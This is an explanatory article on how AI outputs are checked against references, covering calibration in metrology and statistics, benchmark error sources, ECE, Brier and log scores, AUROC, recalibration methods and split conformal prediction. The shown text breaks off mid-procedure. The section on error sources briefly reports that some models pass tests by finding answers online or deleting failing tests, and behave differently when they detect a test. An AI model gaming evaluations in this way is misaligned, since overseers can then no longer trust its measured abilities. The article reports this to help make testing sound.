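# Checking AI outputs against ground truth: calibration, benchmarks and their limits

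## What it means to check an AI output against a reference

Checking an AI output means comparing it with something that people have better reason to trust. A developer, for example, compares a model's answers with an answer sheet. A hospital compares a system's readings of scans with those of its radiologists. The result is usually a number, such as the percentage of outputs that were right, which people use to decide how far to rely on outputs that nobody has checked. Engineers and scientists made such comparisons long before AI existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. The word "calibration" has a strict meaning in the science of measurement and a different one in statistics, and everyday AI testing often involves neither kind of calibration.

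### Calibration and traceability in measurement science

In the International Vocabulary of Metrology, the official dictionary of measurement science, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines calibration as an operation in two steps. To calibrate a thermometer, for example, a laboratory puts it in a water bath beside a better one, whose error it knows to within a hundredth of a degree. Suppose the better thermometer reads 20.0 °C and the ordinary one reads 20.3 °C. The laboratory completes the first step by repeating the comparison at several temperatures and recording the uncertainty in both thermometers' readings. In the second step, it leaves the ordinary thermometer as it is and turns the comparisons into a rule for reading it, such as subtracting 0.3 °C near 20 °C and allowing for a stated amount of uncertainty.

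A reference thermometer can be trusted because someone has compared it with a more accurate one. JCGM's *metrological traceability* defines a result as traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a stated reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a typical example. An instrument company sends its reference standard to NIST, which calibrates it and returns it with a report of the results and their uncertainty. The company uses the reference standard to maintain a working standard, which it then uses to calibrate its customers' instruments. After a suitable interval, the customers send their instruments back and the company recalibrates them.

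Before the redefinition that governments approved in 2018, the kilogram was defined by a single metal cylinder. Laboratories that worked with much smaller masses had to relate them to the cylinder through a series of comparisons, and the uncertainty grew with each comparison, as Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021) explain in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy*. They also warn that traceability belongs to a measurement result, never to an instrument or a laboratory, so owning a calibrated scale does not make every weighing traceable, and that a traceable result may still be unsuitable for its purpose. A scale with an uncertainty of five grams is adequate for weighing flour but not a drug dose, even if every comparison in its calibration chain was done properly.

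Their treatment of counting comes closest to the AI case. A technician who looks at 100 white blood cells and finds 63 neutrophils (one common type) might report 63, give or take 8, because another smear from the same patient would give a somewhat different count. Someone has to settle, with pictures and descriptions, which cells count as neutrophils, since the International System of Units supplies no such standard. The numbers themselves need no calibration. A test score is also a count, so "63 correct out of 100" depends on someone's standard for what counts as correct.

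### Calibration in statistics, and scoring against a benchmark

In statistics, calibration means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated at 80% if it rains on 80 of the 100 days for which they gave an 80% chance of rain. Outcomes serve as the reference standard, but checking calibration takes many of them, because a single dry day does not refute an 80% forecast.

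Most AI testing doesn't involve probabilities. When a company reports that it has checked a model, it usually means that it ran the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with reference answers and a scoring rule, and counted the successes. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a physical mark from which surveyors measured heights. A model can do well on a benchmark without stating how sure it is, so a high score doesn't show whether the model is calibrated in the statistical sense.

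### The basic terms

A medical example can introduce most of the vocabulary. Some wristbands record the pulse with a light sensor, and a model can use the recording to predict whether the wearer has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) uses this task as a case study, but the setup and figures below are invented.

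The *reference* is whatever people compare the output with, such as a cardiologist's reading of an electrocardiogram from the same half-minute. The *ground truth* is the fact that the reference is meant to record; here, whether the heart was actually fibrillating during that half-minute. Many writers use "ground truth" for the reference itself, which makes it hard to say that a reference is wrong. An *answer key* is the set of reference answers that comes with a benchmark, such as the cardiologists' labels for 1,000 recordings that researchers publish for others to test on. The *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether an output matches the reference. A few lines of code can grade one-word labels, but the grader for a written diagnosis may be another language model, called a *judge model*.

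*Accuracy* is the share of outputs that are correct, so a model that gets 940 out of 1,000 right has an accuracy of 94%. Testers actually measure the share that the grader matched to the reference, which they hope is nearly the same. *Confidence* is the probability a system gives that its output is correct, as when the model returns "atrial fibrillation, 80%". *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and how often the outputs are correct. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to give correct outputs higher confidence than incorrect ones, as when the model gives most of its correct labels 95% and most of its mistakes 60%.

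The *base rate* is how common an outcome is in the population. If 50 of the 1,000 recordings show atrial fibrillation, the base rate is 5%. The base rate is easy to forget, but it affects how to interpret the other figures. In this example, a program that always answers "normal" has an accuracy of 95%, one point better than the model, even though it misses every case of atrial fibrillation.

### The forecaster who always states the base rate

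Calibration has the same weakness. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a city, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning for a year. It rains on about 30% of those days, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A reservoir manager could still use the 30% figure, but could find it in any table of the local climate.

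A language model's confidence scores can be well calibrated but lack discrimination, meaning that they don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If a model answers 70% of a company's questions correctly and attaches 70% confidence to every answer, the company knows roughly how many mistakes to expect, but the scores don't help it choose which answers to send to a human for review.

Poor calibration is less serious if the forecasts still separate wet days from dry ones. Suppose a second forecaster gives 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one. These probabilities are badly calibrated, but anyone with a year of records can see that 60% means rain and 40% means none, and can read the forecasts that way. This doesn't work for a forecaster who gives 30% every day, because the forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. That forecaster's calibration also depends on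 the local climate, and 30% would be wrong in a drier city.

### The chain of a check

A check has five steps. The system produces an output, someone chooses a reference, a grader compares the two, someone summarises the results over many cases, and someone applies the summary to future use. Errors can enter at each step, and the final percentage doesn't show where they entered.

Elicitation error arises when the outputs in a test are not typical of what the system does, or could do, in use. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by an international network of nine countries and the European Union, describes several causes. A prompt that suits one model may work badly with another. The company hosting a model may run a degraded version of it. Outputs vary from run to run, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. Some models pass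 without doing the task, by finding the answers online or removing the test that their code fails, and some behave differently when the input contains signs of a test.

Reference error is a gap between the reference and the ground truth. The cardiologist may have misread the electrocardiogram, or someone may have copied the label wrongly. In some cases, as Bilson and colleagues point out, the same observation can come from more than one class, so the input alone cannot determine which label is right. NAAIMES warns that deciding to automate grading pushes testers towards whatever a machine can score easily, which may be only a stand-in for what they wanted to know.

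Grading errors can make the comparison unreliable even when the reference is sound. A program that looks for exact matches will reject "one half" if the answer key has "0.5", and a judge model may accept a fluent but wrong answer. NAAIMES therefore advises testers to compare a judge model's verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) did this for a trial benchmark of chatbot replies to American teenagers with mental-health problems. Their judge model agreed exactly with expert judgement on 77% of 30 sampled items. Because the sample is small, agreement over many more items could plausibly lie between about 59% and 88%.

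Summarizing the results can also introduce error. A percentage from a few dozen cases is a rough estimate, yet Keller, Steed and Bergman report in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that some published benchmark results have no error bars. The score also depends on how the tester combines repeated attempts. A model that solves a task on one attempt in five scores 20% if the tester averages the attempts and 100% if any success counts. A summary can also hide what the user most needs to know, such as how serious the failures are. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or solely on the share of outputs that pass or fail, a measure that counts a mildly rude reply the same as a dangerous one.

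Transfer error occurs when someone applies the summary to cases outside the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. People often want to generalize further, from questions to an ability. A tester can directly measure accuracy on textbook linear algebra, but "mathematical reasoning" is an abstraction. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) argues that the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the evidence has to be.

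Base rates also complicate this step. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate and toxicity. Yu and colleagues estimated exposure by multiplying the share it did not refuse in each category by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Although the refusal rates are similar, the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity, partly because users make hate and toxicity requests nearly three times as often.

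### References with no chain behind them

A properly documented weighing can be traced through a chain of calibrations to the definition of the kilogram. Most AI references can't be traced that far. At best, a judge model's labels have been checked for agreement with a sample of human labels, which depend on the training and care of the people who gave them, and the chain generally stops there. Yu and colleagues found that few safety benchmarks attempt traceable calibration. Only 79 of the 210 ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard, and the "true value" behind the scores is typically the verdict of an automated labeller or a judge model. They name MEDFAIR as an exception because it ties its fairness measures to established measures of clinical performance. Without such a tie, a score has no known relation to anything outside the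 test, so a fall in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't show that users meet half as much harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds more generally that methods for assessing AI risk mostly lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

Part of the difficulty is that benchmarks, unlike rulers and scales, measure abstract qualities, and only indirectly (*The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). Metrology has also been slow to deal with categories. A classifier's output is a label such as "normal", which has no size and no place in an order, and Bilson and colleagues note that neither the international vocabulary nor its companion guide on uncertainty covers the uncertainty of such labels. But the draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went out for a vote between April and July 2026, has a new chapter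 on properties of this kind, with entries for their calibration and traceability. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), a workshop in November 2025 concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology.

Labels can be established carefully, as an example in Possolo and colleagues shows. NIST sells a reference material made from the ginkgo tree, *Ginkgo biloba*. To establish the species, its scientists sequenced the plant's DNA and rated their confidence on a four-step scale, from "ambiguous" to "most confident". NIST certifies an identity only at the top step. The makers of an answer key could likewise record how they arrived at each answer and how sure they are of it. They would have to be careful about dropping doubtful items, though, since a benchmark made up only of answers that everyone is sure of is likely to be easy.

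## Measuring whether stated probabilities match outcomes

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and assigns each answer a probability of being right. It assigns 90% to 600 answers, of which 480 (80%) are right, and 60% to the other 400, of which 200 (50%) are right. The model is overconfident by ten percentage points at both levels.

When a model uses only two confidence levels, anyone can check from the counts of right and wrong answers whether its stated probabilities match outcomes. Many models use hundreds of different confidence values, so testers need a way to summarise the comparison. The usual summaries are easy to compute, but they can make a model look better or worse calibrated than it is.

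### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, a tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. Each bin becomes one point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The model in the example has two points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.5), both below the diagonal.

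In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used these diagrams to compare two image classifiers. A five-layer network of an old design stayed close to the diagonal, while a more accurate 110-layer network was clearly overconfident. They also point out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains. A point far from the line may come from 5,000 answers or from five, so it helps to print the counts beside the diagram.

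Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, where each bin counts in proportion to the answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the example, the 90% bin has a gap of |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.10 and holds 0.6 of the answers, so it contributes 0.06. The 60% bin has the same gap and holds 0.4 of the answers, so it contributes 0.04. The ECE is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10.

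Scientific papers usually report ECE, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (again 0.10 here). Neither number shows whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

A model can easily get a low ECE by stating the same confidence in every answer. Like the forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain, the model could have stated 68% confidence in every answer, matching its overall accuracy, and its ECE would have been zero. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of the same problem on easy tests, where a model can get a deceptively low ECE by always stating high confidence.

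### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule scores each forecast separately once the outcome is known, so it needs no bins. The Brier score is the average of the penalty (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. In the example, the penalty at 90% is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 480 × 0.01 + 120 × 0.81 + 200 × 0.16 + 200 × 0.36 = 206, and dividing by the 1,000 answers gives a Brier score of 0.206.

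The log score penalizes each answer by minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The penalty at 90% is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 for a right answer and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 for a wrong one. The average over the 1,000 answers is 0.612. The log and Brier rules differ most on wrong answers given with near certainty. For a wrong answer at 99.9%, the Brier penalty is 0.998, not much more than at 90%, while the log penalty is 6.9. At 100%, the log penalty for a wrong answer is infinite, so a single one makes the average infinite.

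Both rules are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can never expect to do better by stating something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if they should always expect to do worse. For the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has probability q of being right, but states p. The expected penalty is

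$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't control the last term. The term (p − q)² is zero if the forecaster states the probability they believe and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% expects a penalty of 0.16 if they state 80% and 0.17 if they state 90%.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, without the square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.32 for stating 80% but only 0.20 for stating 100%, so the rule would encourage exaggeration. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which outcome the forecaster rates most likely, so 51% and 99% receive the same score on a yes-or-no question.

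Scores are directly comparable only if the forecasters faced the same cases, as Gneiting and Raftery point out. A model that gets 95% of a set of easy questions right, and always states 95%, has a Brier score of 0.0475. That looks far better than the example's 0.206, even though the model states the same confidence for right and wrong answers. Meteorologists try to allow for differences in difficulty with skill scores, which measure the improvement over a simple reference forecast. In the example, stating 68% every time would score 0.2176, so 0.206 is an improvement of about 5%. But skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from misstating probabilities becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

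### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score of 0.206 could come from miscalibrated probabilities, from uninformative ones or from outcomes that are hard to predict. Murphy found a way to separate these, also in 1973:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2 \;+\; \bar y(1-\bar y)$$

In this formula, p_k is one of the model's stated probabilities, n_k is the number of answers given that probability, ȳ_k is the share of those answers that are right, and ȳ is the share of all answers that are right. The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

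Uncertainty is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176, the Brier score of someone who states the base rate every time. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group lies from the overall accuracy. The groups are right 80% and 50% of the time, against 68% overall, so resolution is 0.6 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.18² = 0.0216. It lowers the Brier score, so higher is better. Here it is about a tenth of the uncertainty, so the model's confidence carries only a little information about which answers are right.

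Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Here it is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.010. Subtracting resolution (0.0216) and adding uncertainty (0.2176) gives a Brier score of 0.206.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the reliability and resolution terms are also differences between Brier scores. Replacing the model's 90% with 80% and its 60% with 50% lowers the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.196, and this drop of 0.010 is the reliability term. Always forecasting 68% gives a score of 0.2176, which is 0.0216 higher than the score of the corrected probabilities, and that difference is the resolution term.

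This matters when choosing between systems. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can fix reliability but cannot improve resolution, so a model with poor calibration and high resolution may be the better one to start from. The improvement of 0.010 is somewhat too high, though, because the same answers were used to correct the probabilities and to test them. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the sample decomposition overstates what recalibration could achieve.

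In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found a case where the worse measure of confidence had the better ECE. They measured confidence in small open-weight language models in several ways, including asking the model how sure it was and sampling ten answers to see how far they agreed. On the same 842 questions, stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement between samples had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence did well on ECE mainly because it stayed near the base rate of 28%.

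With a base rate of 28.15%, their three terms for stated confidence add up to 0.1724, but the actual Brier score is 0.1713. Siegert explains that this happens because the usual calculation replaces different probabilities in the same bin with their average, so it decomposes the score of a slightly different set of forecasts.

### AUROC

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

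The example has 680 right answers and 320 wrong ones, which make 217,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 480 × 200 = 96,000 of them. Another 97,600 are ties, which count as half each and add 48,800. The AUROC is therefore 144,800 / 217,600, or about 0.67.

The curve shows what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong ones a user accepts by taking only answers above a given confidence level. Accepting those at 90% keeps 480 of the 680 right answers (71%) and lets through 120 of the 320 wrong ones (37.5%). This pair of percentages is one point on the curve, and the other cut-offs give the rest.

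AUROC depends only on the ranking of the probabilities, so correcting the model's 90% and 60% to 80% and 50% leaves it unchanged. The table compares the original probabilities with the corrected ones and with a constant 68%.

| Probabilities | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as stated | 0.10 | 0.206 | 0.612 | 0.67 |
| 80% and 50%, corrected | 0 | 0.196 | 0.578 | 0.67 |
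| 68% for every answer | 0 | 0.218 | 0.627 | 0.50 |

Always stating 68% does as well on ECE as the corrected probabilities and better than the original ones, but it has the worst Brier and log scores of the three.

### How bins and small samples distort the error

The model in the example states only two probabilities, so each can have its own bin. If a bin contains different probabilities, errors inside it can cancel. Suppose a model states 85% confidence in 300 answers and gets 285 of them right (95%), and states 95% confidence in another 300 and gets 255 right (85%). Both stated probabilities are off by ten percentage points. But a tester who puts all 600 answers in one bin finds an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 90%, and so records no error.

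Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the true calibration error but can greatly understate it. If a model's confidence varies continuously, then for any choice of bins there are possible outcomes that give a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. They also tested an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, after correcting its probabilities by a common method. With 15 bins, the root-mean-square calibration error was about 0.02. Finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that, and even finer bins might have revealed more.

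Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster assigns a 50% probability to each of 50 answers. On average 25 will be right, but any one sample may well have 22 or 29. The average gap between the observed share and 50% is about 5.6 points, purely by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Halving the chance gap takes four times as many answers.

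In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues used simulation to measure the upward bias of expected calibration error (ECE) in small samples. They created data from a model that was perfectly calibrated by design, drew samples of 200 and computed ECE with the usual 15 bins of equal width. Across a million repetitions, the result was consistently well above zero. In small tests, this bias grows as calibration improves and is worst for perfectly calibrated models. If a bin has a real gap of ten points between confidence and accuracy, chance makes it look larger about as often as smaller, but if the real gap is zero, chance can only make it look larger.

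*The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of a real language model on subsets drawn repeatedly from 771 test items on gender bias. The average ECE was 0.240 with 500 items and 0.263 with 50. ECE varied about five times as much across the 50-item subsets as across the 500-item subsets.

In the 1,000-answer example, a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% and 60% equally often would show an ECE of about 0.014 by chance. The measured ECE of 0.10 is much higher. With only 100 answers split the same way, chance would produce an ECE of about 0.04.

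Adding bins reduces the cancelling but leaves fewer answers in each bin, which makes the gaps due to chance larger. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that ECE can come out too high or too low depending on the number chosen. Binning is also harder for language models because they tend to state a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) looked at GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Most of the model's confidence values were 90, 95 or 100, so shifting a bin boundary slightly moved many answers at once. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

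One simple repair is to give each bin the same number of answers instead of the same width, which Roelofs and colleagues found less biased for every binned measure they tried. They also propose a "sweep", which starts with two bins and adds more as long as accuracy still rises with confidence from bin to bin. The choice of measure can affect which recalibration method is selected. In their test on ten image classifiers, selecting by standard ECE led to the best method three times and selecting by the sweep led to it seven times, judged by their most careful estimate of the true error.

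Another repair is to estimate how much of the error is due to chance and subtract it. For squared error, this means subtracting ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k)/(n_k − 1) from each group's squared gap. For 50 answers at 50%, the correction is about 0.005, which on average exactly cancels the squared gap that chance produces. In the 1,000-answer example, it lowers the reliability term only from 0.0100 to 0.0096. Kumar and colleagues show that, with this correction, the sample testers need grows with the square root of the number of confidence levels instead of the number itself.

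Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use the data to set the bins for a reliability diagram. Their method orders the answers by confidence and merges neighbours wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises, so everyone who runs it on the same data gets the same diagram. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) adds a shaded band showing where the curve would probably lie if the probabilities were perfectly calibrated. If the curve stays inside the band, chance alone could explain its distance from the diagonal.

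### Distance from calibration

Even with unlimited data and no bins, a small improvement in a model's stated probabilities can make its ECE much worse. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) give an example in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*. A model answers two equally common kinds of question, always getting one kind wrong and the other right. If it states 50% every time, it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. If it instead states 49% for the kind it gets wrong and 51% for the kind it gets right, each probability moves one percentage point closer to the outcome. But the ECE jumps to 0.49, because none of the answers at 49% are right and all of those at 51% are.

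With bins of equal width, the measured error depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An odd number puts predictions of 49% and 51% in the same middle bin, where their errors cancel, while an even number separates them at 50% and gives an error of nearly one half.

They propose measuring the distance from calibration instead, which is the smallest average change that would make the model's probabilities perfectly calibrated. For the model that states 49% and 51%, this distance is at most 0.01, because moving each probability by one percentage point makes both 50%. In the 1,000-answer example, it is at most 0.10.

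Nobody can calculate this distance from the stated probabilities and outcomes alone, because it also depends on which inputs received which probabilities. Two models with identical records can therefore be at different distances. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the best possible upper and lower limits based on those records can be as far apart as a number and its square, such as 0.1 and 0.01, up to a constant factor. They also identify measures that estimate the distance as closely as this gap allows. One of them, smooth calibration error, replaces the sharp edges of bins with weights that change gradually, so a small change in the probabilities can make only a small change in the result.

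Błasiok and colleagues recommend that testers who want to keep using bins shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the error. The sum is a cautious upper limit on the distance from calibration. With ten equal bins, for example, a binned error of 0.02 guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.12.

### Calibration beyond the top answer

ECE normally uses only the probability of the top answer, but a classifier may give a probability to every possible answer, and users may care about the less likely ones. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. Suppose it gives these same probabilities for 1,000 patients, of whom 500 have benign tumours and 300 have the aggressive cancer. The ECE for its top answer is zero,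 even though its probabilities implied only 100 cases of the aggressive cancer.

A tester can catch such errors by computing the calibration error for each possible answer separately and averaging the results. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) compares the common measures and finds that an ECE of zero is the weakest guarantee, because a model that is perfectly calibrated by any other measure also has an ECE of zero, but the reverse does not hold.

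*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict whether patients have certain medical conditions. Calibration was much worse for the presence of a condition than for its absence. The gap appeared with every number of bins the researchers tried, so the choice of bin count does not explain it.

### What a report of calibration should contain

The most useful data to publish is each stated probability and whether the answer was right. Anyone can then compute every measure described here, with any bins they like. If that is impossible, the next best option is a table of counts for each level of confidence.

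Readers also need to know how the probabilities were obtained. Ghosh and colleagues asked the same models for their confidence in three formats and found that the results barely correlated, so a report should include the wording of the request. It should also include the reference, the grader and whether the probabilities cover only the top answer. An ECE should come with the number and type of bins, and with the value that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance in a sample of that size. A Brier or log score should come with the base rate. AUROC or the resolution term shows whether the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

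In the 1,000-answer example, the model got 68% of the questions right. It stated a probability of 90% for 600 answers, of which 80% were right (95% confidence interval 77–83%), and 60% for the other 400, of which 50% were right (45–55%). With one bin for each stated probability, the ECE was 0.10, while chance alone would produce about 0.014. The Brier score was 0.206, with reliability 0.010, resolution 0.0216 and uncertainty 0.2176, and the AUROC was 0.67.

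## Correcting probabilities, and what a correction guarantees

When a model states 90% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, developers can correct the stated probability without changing the model, which is called recalibration. They collect answers already known to be right or wrong, called a calibration set, and use them to fit a rule that converts each stated probability into a more accurate one. They then test the rule on other answers, because a rule tends to look better on the data used to fit it.

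Recalibration often works well on average, but users usually want stronger guarantees. A patient wants a probability that holds for people like them, and a company wants one that holds in every language its customers use. Some of these guarantees are possible but involve trade-offs, and others are mathematically impossible.

### Four ways to correct a probability

*Histogram binning* replaces each stated probability with the accuracy of its bin in the calibration set. In the 1,000-answer example, 90% becomes 80% and 60% becomes 50%. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error, so it needs many answers in every bin. Measuring an accuracy of around 80% to within three percentage points takes about 700 answers per bin, or 7,000 for ten bins. With only 50 answers in a bin, the correction could easily be ten points off. The method also gives every answer in a bin the same probability,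 which removes any useful differences between them.

*Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve instead. John Platt devised it for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities. The corrected probability is

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

where z is the model's raw score. If the model gives only a probability p, developers can use its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as z. They choose the a and b that give the best log score on the calibration set. In the example, a = 0.774 and b = −0.314 turn 90% into 80% and 60% into 50%. Two numbers can be estimated from far fewer answers than ten bins can, and the curve also covers probabilities that never came up in the calibration set.

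Platt scaling fails when the true correction doesn't follow such a curve. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) gives an example from US census survey data on laptop computers. Platt scaling raised one measure of miscalibration from 0.035 to 0.383, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.013. The result also depends on the input to the formula. The popular software library scikit-learn applies the formula to the probabilities themselves, although Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, call log-odds the more natural input.

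*Isotonic regression* assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It groups the calibration answers as the reliability diagrams of Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan do, and replaces each stated probability with the accuracy of its group. Suppose 66 of 100 answers at 70% are right, but only 62 of 100 at 80%. The method merges the two groups and assigns 64% to both. Unlike histogram binning, it chooses the bin edges from the data, but it is unreliable at the extremes. If the five most confident answers in the calibration set happen to be right, it changes their probability to 100%, and a single later mistake at that level makes the log score infinite.

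A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. *Temperature scaling* first divides every logit by the same number T, which is the only number it adjusts. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Setting T to 2 changes them to 51%, 31% and 19%. The ranking of the answers never changes, so the model's top answer and its accuracy stay the same.

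In the 1,000-answer example, each answer is either right or wrong, so the method divides the log-odds by T. A temperature of about 1.585 turns 90% into the correct 80%, but it turns 60% into 56% instead of the correct 50%. One parameter can't correct both groups. No finite temperature can even turn 60% into 50%, because dividing positive log-odds never brings them to zero. In practice, developers would choose the temperature with the best log score over all 1,000 answers. That temperature is about 1.64, and it turns 90% into 79% and 60% into 56%. Either temperature lowers the ECE from 0.10 to about 0.03.

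The table shows what each method does to the two stated probabilities and to a new answer's probability of 75%, which doesn't occur in the calibration set.

| Method | Numbers to fit | 90% becomes | 60% becomes | 75% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | One per bin | 80% | 50% | No data |
| Platt scaling | Two | 80% | 50% | 63% |
| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | 80% | 50% | Anything from 50% to 80% |
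| Temperature scaling (T = 1.585) | One | 80% | 56% | 67% |

Temperature scaling is the least flexible of these methods, but it did best in the image tests of Guo and colleagues. It reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for histogram binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. Temperature scaling fits only one number, which was nearly enough because the network was overconfident in much the same way throughout. Matrix scaling, a far more flexible method, raised the ECE to 25.5%. With 100 classes, it had to fit 10,100 numbers using only 5,000 images. The binning methods also tended to change the model's top answer, which lowered its accuracy.

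ECE probably understates the error of temperature scaling in this comparison. Temperature scaling produces many different probabilities, whose errors can cancel within a bin, while histogram binning produces only a few. Berta and colleagues avoid this problem by judging each method by how much it improves a proper score. In nearly 2,000 experiments on image and tabular data, smooth curves still did better than binning. Machine-learning models did poorly as correction rules unless they were designed for calibration.

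A correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open language models on multiple-choice questions. For a version of Llama 3.1, a temperature fitted on general questions raised the ECE from 0.178 to 0.251, while one fitted on questions like those in the test lowered it to 0.022. Fitting on general questions also worsened calibration for one other model but improved it for the other two. They therefore prefer to adjust the model itself during training.

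### Split conformal prediction

A fitted correction is an estimate, and nobody knows exactly how far off it is. Split conformal prediction provides a guarantee of a different kind. Instead of a probability for one answer, it gives a range or a set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate, however poor the model is. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain it with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. With invented numbers, the procedure is:

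1. Train the model on some of the patients and set aside the others, say 999, for calibration.
2. For each of the 999, record a score, which here is the distance between the predicted and the actual fall in blood pressure.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the error target and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases and a 10% error target, this is 0.9 × 1,000, so take the 900th smallest score.
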